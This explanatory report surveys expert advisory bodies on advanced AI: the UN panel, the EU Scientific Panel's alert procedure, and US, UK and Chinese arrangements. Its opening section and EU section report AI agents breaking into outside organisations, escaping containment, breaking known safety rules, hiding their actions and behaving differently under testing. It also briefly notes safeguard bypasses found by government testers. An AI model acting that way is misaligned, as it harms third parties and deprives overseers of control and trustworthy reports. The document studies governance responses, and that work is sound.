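The panel published its first thematic brief on 21 September 2026. It concerns an incident that summer in which AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download. The panel thought the simplest lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices and that safeguards were not keeping up with capabilities. It was more concerned that today's training methods may produce agents that pursue their own goals, break safety rules they know about and hide what they have done.

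Bengio said that three conditions for loss of control had come together in a real system: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. These closely resemble the three conditions in the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which Bengio also worked on. That report concluded in February that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control. The two documents don't quite contradict each other, because they define the term differently. Under the UN panel's definition, control is lost once people can no longer count on being able to steer, limit or halt an AI system that acts on its own. The International AI Safety Report also requires that there be no clear path to regaining control. An incident that people managed to halt can come much closer to meeting the panel's definition than the earlier one, so an official who quotes either document should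 say which definition it uses.

The panel declined to predict severe loss of control, but it also declined to treat that uncertainty as evidence that AI agents will stay controllable. It concluded that halting this incident gave no assurance that more capable agents could be controlled. Because a local failure could spread across organisations and borders, the panel suggested that AI safety may now be a question of collective security as well as of how companies govern themselves. It reviewed methods that aviation, medicine and cybersecurity already use, such as incident reporting and independent scrutiny, which is about as close to a recommendation as its mandate allows.

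The brief came out as an "advance unedited version", the UN's usual label for a text that has not yet been edited. Readers can infer little about the science from the label. Oweke, writing before the brief appeared, noted that thematic briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than annual reports. It is unclear whether all 40 members approved this brief, as they had the Preliminary Report.

A brief on capacity-building followed in November. China had urged the panel in February to treat this as a core issue, and many developing countries had asked for help with it in June. The panel found that countries can benefit from AI without building frontier models, according to the UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*. Applications designed for specific tasks in health and agriculture already have documented benefits. The panel also found that users can get around a model's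 safety protections more easily in some languages with little training data. Ressa's list of possible subjects for briefs in June included the environment, child safety and governance instruments, but neither agent misalignment nor capacity-building, so the panel can evidently change its plans quickly.

### Does the shared wording hide disagreement?

In a disclaimer in its Preliminary Report, the panel calls the text a "broad consensus" and says it expects no member to endorse every point. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argue in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that this obscures disagreement. They think that 40 experts from many disciplines and regions are bound to disagree, and that much of such a panel's value comes from showing where they do. (Dignum is not opposed to the idea of a panel, since she sat on the UN advisory body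 that recommended creating it.) They add that the panel has an explicit mandate to document disagreement. The resolution mentions only synthesis and analysis of existing research, but the panel itself describes its mandate as including this task, so it is fair to judge it by that standard.

The executive summary supports the criticism up to a point. Its many hedges, such as "may" and "likely", show uncertainty but don't show whether experts disagree. For example, the panel writes that the gap between AI capabilities and risk management may lead to catastrophic outcomes, but a minister can't tell from the summary whether nearly all specialists accept that or only a narrow majority. Bengio was more helpful at the launch, where he said that some researchers think AI has reached a plateau, though he saw no evidence for it, while others expect rapid progress to continue. He also said that economists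 typically disagree about AI because they have different expectations of how capable it will become, so a finance ministry can see which assumption to examine.

There is also evidence on the other side. Ressa said the report flags macroeconomics and labour markets as areas where the science allows no confident conclusions. Every member also had the chance to dissent in public and nobody did, though this is weaker evidence than it looks. The chance came when the report was nearly finished, and dissenting meant breaking with 39 colleagues. A member who merely thought one paragraph was overconfident would probably not have dissented.

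The panel's defence of shared wording is reasonable. Ressa says that when 40 scientists from different contexts must agree, they move towards the centre, so readers get "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". If experts from China, Iran, Israel, Russia and the United States all sign a report, no government can easily dismiss it as a rival's propaganda. A report that recorded every disagreement would give each government a dissenter to quote.

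The co-chairs also had reasons to hurry. Bengio pointed out that studies of AI's effects can take months or years to appear, and that companies don't wait for them before deploying new systems. If the panel had spent another six months setting out its members' differences, the delegates in Geneva would have met without a report.

At the launch, Ressa called the report "the minimum we all agree on", which is accurate only if every member agreed to every sentence. Bengio had told the General Assembly that agreement sometimes meant writing about what a sufficient majority agreed on. If a majority was enough, some sentences may go further than some members would, which makes the report more like an average of members' views than a minimum. It could then overstate the panel's concern on one subject and understate it on another, and outsiders couldn't tell which.

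Tucker and colleagues want the panel to publish its threshold for consensus, set out competing scientific views with the basis for each, and use calibrated language to show how strong the evidence is. None of this should take long, and a paragraph on who disagrees and why may well be quicker to write than a sentence that 40 people can accept. Tucker and colleagues also want summaries of meetings and records of the panel's deliberations. That request is harder to grant because the panel limits access to its meetings and documents to protect members from interference. An expert from a country that punishes dissent might speak less freely if officials at home could read the minutes.

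## What can an expert panel do when the law gives it powers?

Unlike the UN panel and the International AI Safety Report, the European Union's Scientific Panel can require officials to respond to it. If a majority of its members vote to send a qualified alert (a formal warning about a model), the AI Office has two weeks to decide whether to act on it. The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models.

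Article 68 of the Act provides for the panel. Articles 90, 91 and 92 cover alerts, requests for information and evaluations of models. Most of the procedure is in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025).

### What the panel is for

Most of the panel's work is ordinary advice. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), its members help develop benchmarks and other methods for testing models, and advise the AI Office on which models to classify as posing systemic risk. National market surveillance authorities, which police products already on sale, can also ask the panel for help, but the AI Office decides whether each request is necessary and proportionate.

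Classification matters because developers of models with systemic risk must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from cyberattack. The Act presumes that models above its computing threshold pose systemic risk, but the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it has equivalent capabilities or impact. It considers factors such as the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), the size of the training data and the number of registered users. Judging equivalence will probably become a bigger part of the job, because developers keep getting more capability out of the same amount of computing.

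The Commission can also appoint individual members to evaluate a model on its behalf. It must first check that the appointment wouldn't compromise their other work for the panel.

### One alert, step by step

Suppose a panel member who studies cybersecurity tests a newly released model and finds that it can break into control software used by electricity grids in six European countries. The Commission may appoint a rapporteur, a member who leads the work, and two contributors for any of the panel's tasks. But members can prepare alerts on their own initiative, so she can start on one at once. She will probably be unpaid, because members earn fees only for tasks that the AI Office has requested.

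The panel can issue an alert only if it has reason to suspect that a model either poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The second ground lets the panel flag a dangerous model that the AI Office has not classified. Our cybersecurity specialist would use the first, because a risk to six countries' grids is clearly not just local.

The alert must give a contact point at the developer, describe the facts and explain the reasons for concern. "Reason to suspect" is a fairly low standard, and she doesn't have to prove that anyone has attacked a grid. She would probably attach a log of her tests and a note on which software is vulnerable. If three members want to hear from stakeholders first, the chair can ask for a hearing. But the hearing's conclusions become public, so it is a poor place to discuss an unfixed flaw.

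She then needs 31 votes, because the regulation requires a simple majority of all 60 panel members. An abstention therefore has the same effect as a vote against. The Commission set this threshold because an alert could have serious consequences for a developer. The panel's rules of procedure may provide for a silence procedure, in which members who don't object by a deadline count as agreeing. But the panel can adopt those rules only in agreement with its secretariat, which the AI Office runs with the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service.

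If the vote passes, the panel sends the alert to the AI Office through a secure channel, and can later use that channel to correct or withdraw it. The office has two weeks from receiving a complete alert to decide whether to launch measures or close the alert. If the office asks for more information, the alert counts as incomplete until the answer arrives, so a few rounds of questions could extend the process to two months.

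Before launching measures, the AI Office must inform the AI Board, on which the member states sit. The secretariat then consults the panel's chair and appoints a rapporteur and two contributors to advise the Commission. The procedure doesn't require a rapporteur before this point, and the rapporteur need not be the member who raised the concern.

In this example the Commission would probably start by demanding the developer's own test results under Article 91. Under Article 92 it could evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. If the evaluation raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, Article 93 would let the Commission ask the developer to reduce that risk. The Commission can also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The developer might offer to make the model refuse requests involving grid software, and the Commission could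 make that promise binding by formal decision. If safeguards are inadequate, the Commission can fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. The regulation sets no deadline for any of these later steps.

The panel can therefore force the AI Office to decide whether to investigate, but it may not learn much about the reasons for the decision. The office must give reasons when it refuses a request for information, but the regulation does not require it to give reasons when it closes an alert, or to tell the AI Board that it has done so. If the office dismissed the warning about the grids, at least 31 experts would know, but possibly nobody else outside the Commission. Requiring the office to explain each closure to the board would take little effort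 and would make it harder to dismiss a warning unnoticed.

### Asking for a company's documents

The panel can ask the Commission to demand documents from a developer, but it can't demand them itself. A request needs the support of one third of the members, or 20 of 60. Unlike an alert, it must come from a member who is already the rapporteur for one of the panel's tasks. The Commission's side appoints rapporteurs, so the panel needs some cooperation from the Commission's side before it can make a request.

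Suppose the AI Office has asked the panel how to detect models that behave differently during tests, and the rapporteur wants a developer's unpublished results. He must show that he can't do the task without them and that he is asking for no more than he needs. The AI Office has two weeks from receiving a complete request to weigh his need for the results against the protection of the developer's trade secrets. It may refuse, with reasons, and it reports regularly to the AI Board on the requests it receives and how it answers them.

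If the office agrees, the Commission can send the developer a formal request under Article 91. The request must state its purpose, set a deadline and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers (Mondaq, *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*).

Only the rapporteur and his two contributors may read the documents that come back, and only for a limited time. This protects trade secrets, but if the documents revealed a danger, these three members would have to persuade at least 28 colleagues who were not allowed to see the evidence to support an alert. The regulation doesn't specify how much the three could tell the others. It would help if the AI Office cleared a summary for the whole panel, and the panel could ask for a provision on this in its rules of procedure.

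### What has the panel done so far?

In July 2025, the Commission planned to rely on the panel's alerts to monitor general-purpose models during the year before its own enforcement powers began, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap*. But there was no panel to send alerts for the first ten months of that year. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced the appointment of the members on 1 June 2026, and the Commission gained its powers on 2 August.

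Bengio, who leads the other two expert bodies, is also one of this panel's 60 members. The members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel*.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests to developers on 29 August. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said that about ten companies with the most advanced models received questions about safety, and a separate group of about 20 received questions about copyright and training data (TVN24, *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją. "Istnieje ryzyko*). The safety questions covered security, the use of outside evaluators and how developers monitor their models after release.

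By then the Hugging Face attack had made loss of control a practical problem for the AI Office. Anthropic had also disclosed that one of its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. Virkkunen called a special meeting of the panel on 9 October, which discussed such incidents and technical developments in monitorability (how well people can follow what a model is doing) and recursive self-improvement (AI systems helping to build more capable successors).

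After that meeting, the panel contributed questions to new information requests for OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The AI Office sent the requests on 6 November, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*. The office asked about every case in which models had broken out of containment, whether any had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in their risk assessments and safety and security practices as a result.

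The Commission needed to make the requests because its information was incomplete. Companies must report serious incidents, and Virkkunen said OpenAI and Anthropic had done so. But ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that she told Portuguese journalists the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press, and that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. An expert panel can suggest good questions, but a company can't disclose an incident it has missed.

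It is unclear how much the panel added, because the Commission has not identified which questions came from it. Even without the panel's help, the AI Office would surely have asked how many incidents there were. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) mentions a question the panel is more likely to have influenced, about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. The panel had discussed this subject four weeks earlier, but the link is only a guess. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* credits the panel's advice for the earlier questions on security, evaluation and monitoring as well, but the office sent those in August, well before the special meeting.

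The Commission says that the panel "contributed questions", which is different from 20 members authorising a rapporteur to make a request. There is no sign that the panel has used that route, and it didn't need to, because the AI Office already wanted the information and was willing to ask for it.

The panel met again on 23 November, in person for the first time. The AI Office described its enforcement work and the subjects on which it wanted scientific help, and members could propose topics of their own. In the afternoon they discussed the scope of their first work in five areas:

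- Evaluations
- Cyber risk
- Harmful manipulation and risks from how people and institutions use AI
- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks
- Loss of control

Nearly six months after its appointment, then, the panel was still deciding what to work on in most of these areas.

As of early December 2026, there is no public record of a qualified alert. The panel could have issued one without it being made public, because the regulation requires the secretariat to publish the panel's opinions and recommendations, with exceptions for confidential matters, but doesn't mention alerts. Still, it would not be surprising if there had been none, since an alert is most useful when the AI Office has overlooked or is ignoring a danger, and the Office was already investigating the most obvious one.

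### Can the panel warn about a model that is still in testing?

The panel's powers may not cover testing, during which OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents have attacked outside organisations. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models that developers use for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers argue this exclusion puts testing outside the Act's scope.

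A Commission official quoted by Punto Informatico took a middle position, saying the Commission would not apply the rules during testing but would if a model got out of its test environment and affected the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Virkkunen has gone further and said the rules cover a model's life cycle, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). A court may eventually have to decide who is right.

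If the official is right, the panel could send an alert about an unreleased model after it had escaped, but perhaps not before. This is a serious limitation because developers' internal systems are so capable. A member who learned that one of these systems had poor containment could still raise it informally with the AI Office, but she would be in the same position as any other adviser, and the office would have no deadline for answering her.

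### The experts who wrote the Code of Practice

A year before the panel existed, another group of outside experts shaped how the EU regulates frontier developers through the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025. The AI Act requires developers to evaluate models with systemic risk and to reduce the dangers, but leaves out most of the detail. The Code provides much of that detail. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary and gives a company a way to show that it complies with the Act. Arab48 lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the signatories.

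Thirteen independent chairs and vice-chairs, most of them academics, led the drafting. They divided the work among four groups, which covered transparency and copyright, systemic risk assessment, technical safeguards, and governance. Close to 1,000 participants from companies, universities, civil society and elsewhere could comment. The chairs published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and revised each in response to comments. Participants could object to a sentence but couldn't veto it, much as with the International AI Safety Report.

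Bengio, who chaired the group on technical safeguards, now sits on the Scientific Panel with three other leaders of the drafting, Markus Anderljung, Céline Castets-Renard and Matthias Samwald. They know what the text was supposed to achieve, which is useful to the AI Office, but they may be slower than a newcomer to notice when one of their provisions isn't working.

The Code's requirement to use outside evaluators began as a research idea. In *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), Toby Shevlane and co-authors including Bengio and Anderljung proposed that developers test models for dangerous capabilities and also give outsiders enough access to do their own assessments. Outsiders may notice things that a developer's staff have missed.

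The first draft of the Code called for independent expert assessment in fairly general terms. By the third draft, signatories would have had to obtain an independent external assessment of systemic risks before releasing a model, unless they could show the model was sufficiently safe. After release, they would also have had to help outsiders explore its risks.

Technology companies objected that this went beyond the Act. They had a point, because Article 55 requires developers to evaluate their models and attack them in tests, but not to bring in outsiders. The companies also objected that qualified evaluators are scarce, and a release could be held up while a developer looked for one. Civil society groups wanted outside scrutiny to be firm and truly independent, and some complained that the big developers had privileged access to the chairs through separate workshops.

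The final text kept the requirement but narrowed it. Signatories must get qualified independent evaluators to test the model before release, whereas the third draft had called for a broader assessment of its risks. A model is exempt if it is as safe as, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. A developer is also exempt if it looked early for qualified evaluators and couldn't appoint any, for example after a public call open for 20 working days, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable.

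This is a reasonable compromise, though the second exception could become a loophole if developers offer too little money, time or access to attract good outsiders. The AI Office would then have to judge whether developers had searched seriously, and the Scientific Panel could help with questions like this.

The provision already matters in practice. Outside evaluation was one of the subjects of the first requests in August 2026, and Virkkunen said the Commission had sent companies guidance on how to carry it out. She told the Portuguese journalists that the Act itself obliges developers of very capable models to use external experts. But the detailed requirement comes from the Code, and a company that hasn't signed it, such as Meta, could argue that it is allowed to satisfy the Act in another way. Even so, the chairs' wording has given the regulator something specific to ask about. The drafters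 had no statutory powers, but so far they have probably had more effect on developers than the panel has.

### The Advisory Forum

Members of the Scientific Panel serve as individuals and may not work for an AI provider. The Act also provides for an Advisory Forum, where companies and other interested groups have seats. The Forum has 174 members chosen from more than 700 applicants, according to FRA (2026), the EU's fundamental rights agency. That agency is one of five permanent members, along with the EU's cybersecurity agency and three bodies that set European technical standards.

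The Forum advises on much more than general-purpose models, including technical standards and difficulties in implementing the Act. It must meet at least twice a year and report annually on its work, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Advisory Forum*. It can't issue a qualified alert or ask the Commission to obtain a developer's documents, but it has more control over its internal affairs than the panel does. The Forum elects its own co-chairs and writes its own rules, while the Commission appoints the panel's chair on the members' recommendation and the panel's rules need the secretariat's agreement.

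Article 67 of the Act requires a balance between commercial and non-commercial interests and, within the commercial group, between small and larger companies. ECNL, a centre for non-profit law, argues in *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* that the Forum falls short because only 36 of the 174 members represent organisations registered as non-profit. The figure is worrying, but it doesn't prove that the Forum is unbalanced, because some academic members may count as non-commercial without being registered as non-profits, and an industry association can be a non-profit and still represent companies.

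The Forum met for the second time on 16 November 2026 and elected one co-chair from each side. Uuk names them as Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe and Catarina Santos Nunes of Starkdata, a Portuguese AI analytics company. The panel's chair and vice-chair came to discuss how the two bodies could work together. Members also considered advising on AI agents, which the panel is likely to study too. The Forum is well placed to tell the Commission what a rule on agents would cost a small company or how it would affect consumers. The panel should judge whether a particular agent can get out of its test environment, since a vote among interest groups can't answer that.

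## How do national governments take expert advice on advanced AI?

National governments have tried three main designs. The United States has long relied on committees of outside experts, under rules Congress wrote in 1972. The United Kingdom began with an outside board and then hired its own scientists to test models. China draws on expert committees and standards bodies that its ministries and regulators set up and supervise. None of these designs gives experts a power like the EU panel's to trigger a two-week deadline.

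### The American rules for outside committees

By 1970 members of Congress were worried that federal advisory committees had multiplied and that nobody could see how they worked. They responded with the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA). *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)* (Stuessy and Marchsteiner, 2024) explains that the law generally covers any group that a president or an agency sets up or controls to get advice, if at least one member is not a federal employee. Agencies reported 1,021 such committees in the 2023 financial year, and other laws required 58% of them.

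A committee needs a charter that defines its mission and duties before it can meet. According to *An overview*, a guide from GSA, which administers FACA, the charter expires after two years unless the government renews it or another law provides otherwise. The committee's membership must be "fairly balanced" in points of view. Federal officials decide what to do with the committee's advice.

The U.S. Code's *Advisory committee procedures* (2022) requires the government to announce advisory committee meetings in advance and allows members of the public to attend and file statements. They may also inspect the committee's records, including drafts and working papers. The chair must certify that the minutes are accurate. An agency head can close part of a meeting but must give the reasons in writing. The committee must then publish a summary of its activities at least once a year.

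The same section gives the government a good deal of control over meetings. A committee may meet only when a designated federal officer calls the meeting or approves it in advance. The officer must attend and can adjourn the meeting at any time. FACA therefore protects the public from secret advice much better than it protects a committee whose advice the government doesn't want.

The Federal Advisory Committee Act doesn't apply to committees made up entirely of federal employees, to people who give advice individually, or to subcommittees that report only to a parent committee. Congress, and sometimes a department, can also exempt a committee.

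### What happened to two AI committees

Congress called for the National AI Advisory Committee (NAIAC) in a 2020 law, and the committee began work in 2022. It advises the president and a White House office on subjects such as American competitiveness, the workforce, the state of the science and legal rights. NAIAC's *Year-Two Insights Report* (2024) shows a balanced membership that included executives from Google, Salesforce and Anthropic, a trade union official, university professors and the head of a research group that studies technology's effects on society.

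On 28 January 2025, eight days after President Donald Trump's second inauguration, the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC) approved a draft report with ten priorities for him, according to MeriTalk. The committee seems to have been largely inactive since then. In late November 2026, its web page at NIST, the standards agency that supports it, listed no scheduled meetings. The page invited nominations for new members but offered the names of current ones only on request.

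NAIAC therefore still exists in law but shows little sign of activity. It could become inactive without being abolished because a FACA committee can't meet unless an official agrees. Congress could change the committee's status. A House subcommittee held a hearing in January 2026 to inform a possible renewal of the 2020 law, according to the House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026).

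The Department of Homeland Security announced its shorter-lived AI Safety and Security Board in April 2024 to advise on the use of AI in critical infrastructure, such as power grids and water systems. The department's *Establishment of the Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board* (2024) allowed up to 35 members, with the Secretary of Homeland Security choosing them and chairing the board. The department exempted the board from FACA because the subject was sensitive. Members served as representatives of outside interests, not as special government employees, who are part-time advisers subject to federal conflict-of-interest laws. The first members included the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia.

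On 20 January 2025 the acting head of the Department of Homeland Security ended all memberships on its advisory committees, citing a commitment to "eliminating the misuse of resources", according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS terminates all advisory committee members*. The department's *Notice of Termination of Discretionary Federal Advisory Committees* (2025) then abolished the board and seven other bodies with effect from 7 March, a little over ten months after the board was created.

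In *DHS Axes All Advisory Committee Members* (2025), a computer scientist who had worked with two of the department's other committees called the dismissals dangerous and predicted that the replacements would tell the department what it wanted to hear. A more measured letter, published by the Senate Homeland Security Committee (2025), accepted that every president is entitled to choose advisers, but objected that dismissing them all without replacements would interrupt security work, some of which the law required. The letter makes the better criticism, because a new government can reasonably want new people, but this one had no obvious reason to leave the posts empty.

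### Who advises the White House now

The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), which Trump re-established in January 2025, is the main body of outside advisers still in place. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a survey by Congress's audit office, describes its members as experts in science, technology, education and innovation from outside the federal government. One co-chair is David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was the White House's first "AI czar" until he stepped down earlier in 2026. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, also advises the president on AI, according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026). Huang knows the industry extremely well, but Nvidia would sell fewer chips if the government slowed AI developers down.

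The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, is the government's own technical team and grew out of the AI Safety Institute that the Biden administration founded. Its staff can test models, and in 2025 they published a comparison of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American ones. But its priorities have changed. In March 2026, NIST (2026) presented five focus areas: the adoption of AI across the economy, foreign adoption of American AI, competition with China, secure deployment, and protecting American AI from adversaries. Loss of control isn't on the list, though secure deployment could cover some of it. According to FedScoop's *A federal AI consortium reemerges with a new name*, a consortium of more than 280 organisations that had supported the old institute has also changed its scope and dropped "safety" from its name.

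On 4 October 2026 Trump added a third body, the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Trump prefers to call AI in general "super intelligence", so the title doesn't imply that anyone has built a system far beyond human ability. KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026) lists three other members: the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the director of the federal personnel office and the Pentagon's under secretary for research. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, also lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

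Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that the force had 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on what the federal government should do, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces "Super Intelligence Force" to ensure America dominates in AI*. If the 120 days began with the announcement, the report is due at the beginning of February 2027. The force will also review how the government learns of breaches, hacks and other incidents, which is useful after the Hugging Face attack.

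The force is not an expert panel. Clayton is a lawyer who ran the Securities and Exchange Commission and helped set up his law firm's cybersecurity practice, but he has never worked in the technology industry. The force may well consult scientists, but none of the members named so far is serving as a scientist. Those members are all federal officials, so FACA probably doesn't apply. If it doesn't, the public has no right under that law to attend meetings or read the drafts.

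| Body | Members | Under FACA? | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAIAC | Outsiders from companies, universities and non-profits | Yes | Exists in law, apparently idle |
| AI Safety and Security Board | Up to 35 outside representatives | No, exempted | Abolished in March 2025 |
| PCAST | Mostly outsiders | Yes | In place, with Sacks as a co-chair |
| CAISI | Federal staff | No, not a committee | In place within NIST |
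| Super Intelligence Force | Senior federal officials | Probably not | Report due around February 2027 |

### What the White House accord adds

Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence five days before Trump announced the force. The voluntary accord has four layers: each company is to put controls on its models, have an internal team check that the controls work, have an outsider check them again, and report the results to an independent committee of its board.

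The third layer is the only outside scrutiny. The company works with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", who assesses whether its controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. This is closer to an audit than to expert review, because the auditor could confirm that a detection system triggers when the company intended without asking whether it should trigger sooner.

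The companies in the accord are to meet regularly and agree on standards themselves. The accord doesn't create a common government-appointed auditor or prescribe a testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. An auditor's findings go to the board committee, and none of the four layers requires anyone to publish them or send them to the government. A company that already pays outsiders to review its models might not have to change much.

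Still, in the accord six large companies publicly accept that their own checks are not enough, and its text says that it may make sense to turn the steps into law. If Congress does, it will have to decide who picks the auditor and who reads the report. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, fairly sums up the present terms as "police yourselves".

### How the National Academies write a consensus study

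The US government can also buy advice from the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, a private non-profit whose oldest part was chartered by Congress in 1863. In 1997 a court held that FACA applied to the Academies' committees. Congress then exempted them but set separate rules for them, which OpenJurist's *Federal Advisory Committee Act* lists as section 15. The resulting procedure is probably the most careful in American science advice, and the Academies' 2025 report on AI and biosecurity, *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences*, is a good example of its use.

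A study starts with a statement of task, which sets out the only questions the committee may address. In this case the questions came from President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which directed the Defense Department to commission a study of how AI could increase biological risks, especially through models trained on biological data, and how it could reduce them.

The Academies then choose a committee, looking for a balance of expertise and viewpoints. A study of this kind needs expertise in AI, virology and biological weapons. The Academies publish the proposed names for comment. Someone with a conflict of interest can serve only if the Academies decide that the conflict is unavoidable and disclose it.

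The committee hears evidence in public but deliberates in private, without the sponsor, whereas FACA usually requires deliberation to be public. Meeting in private makes it easier for members to change their minds, for example when a virologist realises halfway through that she was wrong.

The Academies then send the draft to outside reviewers whose names the committee doesn't know. The committee must answer every comment and explain why it rejects any, and independent overseers check that the answers are adequate before the report can come out. The published report names the reviewers, though they don't have to endorse its conclusions. The sponsor cannot edit the findings. The International AI Safety Report also takes comments into account, but its public rules don't require a reply to each one.

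The committee concentrated on specialised tools trained on biological data, not on chatbots. It found that these tools could already help design toxins and other fairly simple molecules. They were much less able to make an existing virus more dangerous, and no available tool could design a wholly new virus, largely because the necessary training data didn't exist. Someone would still have to make any design in a laboratory, and AI had not removed that obstacle. The committee recommended watching for new datasets that could expand what the tools can do, and investing in AI for disease surveillance and medical countermeasures.

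That advice gives officials something more specific to monitor than a general warning would have. But the finding on new viruses soon needed a qualification. In September 2025, six months after the report, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford announced that they had used AI models to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and that some of them worked. The result didn't refute the committee, because the researchers had started from a well-known virus that is harmless to people. Still, even a careful statement about what no AI tool can do may need revising within months, and the committee's study had taken about 17 months from the order.

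The Academies published the study in March 2025, even though Trump had revoked the Biden order behind it in January. A committee inside a department could not have counted on being able to do the same.

### The UK's move from advisers to testers

The British government quickly recruited advisers in 2023, but soon decided that it needed more than advice. That year it set up a Frontier AI Taskforce under Ian Hogarth, a technology investor. Hogarth said that the responsible department had only one full-time frontier AI researcher when he arrived in June. In September he announced a seven-member external advisory board that included Bengio; Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI; the director of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency; and others from national security, medicine and government.

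At the Bletchley summit that November, the government turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute. The board was to advise the new institute, but it was never meant to do the technical work. The most important expertise increasingly came from the institute's own staff, recruited from universities and AI companies. Its technical staff has since grown to more than 100.

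These scientists can answer questions that a committee reading papers can't. Suppose a minister wants to know whether a new model's safeguards would stop someone who wanted help with a biological weapon. A committee can compare the developer's account with published research and point out what is missing. The institute can test the model by trying to break its safeguards. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 describes doing this with two models released six months apart. Finding a general way round the safeguards against biological misuse took its experts about ten minutes for the first model and more than seven hours for the second. These tests show the minister, without relying on a company's word, that safeguards can improve quickly but still fail against a determined expert.

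The institute can also test a model before its public release. In 2024, it and its American counterpart did this for OpenAI's o1 and a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It can run the same test on models from competing developers.

The institute was set up without legal power to demand access to models, so it has depended on developers to grant it, and a developer that objects to a test can make the next one harder to arrange. It is not a regulator, so its scientists can tell ministers that a model is dangerous but can't stop its release. They are also civil servants, which makes it awkward for them to object to government decisions in public. An outside committee could have done so in February 2025, when the government changed the institute's name, narrowed its work towards security and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

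### China's expert committees and standards bodies

China has no single equivalent of NAIAC or the British institute. Its best-known official committee is the National New Generation AI Governance Expert Committee, which the science ministry established in 2019 under Xue Lan, a public policy scholar at Tsinghua University. The committee's principles from that year said that AI should be safe and controllable. Its 2021 ethical norms added that people should be able to suspend an AI system at any time and that AI should always remain under meaningful human control. Both documents are short and general, and neither specifies how a developer would show compliance.

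More of the technical detail comes from TC260, a cybersecurity standards committee that brings together officials, companies and research institutes. Its AI Safety Governance Framework of September 2024 treated loss of control as a future risk, and described systems that might acquire resources, copy themselves and seek power. A second version a year later gave more attention to loss of control, and to AI spreading knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The framework isn't binding, but it is clear evidence that these concerns have reached official bodies in China.

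State-backed Chinese researchers have also begun to publish measurements of the risks from AI models. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory released a risk framework, written with the consultancy Concordia AI, and tested a range of Chinese and foreign models against it. No model crossed the laboratory's "red lines", its thresholds for intolerable risk. Most crossed a lower warning line for persuasion and manipulation, and a few reasoning models crossed it for self-replication or deception. Earlier that year several institutions, including Tsinghua and the Shanghai laboratory, formed the China AI Safety and Development Association, which represents China in discussions with other countries' AI safety institutes. The association is a network and seems to have much less capacity of its own than the British institute.

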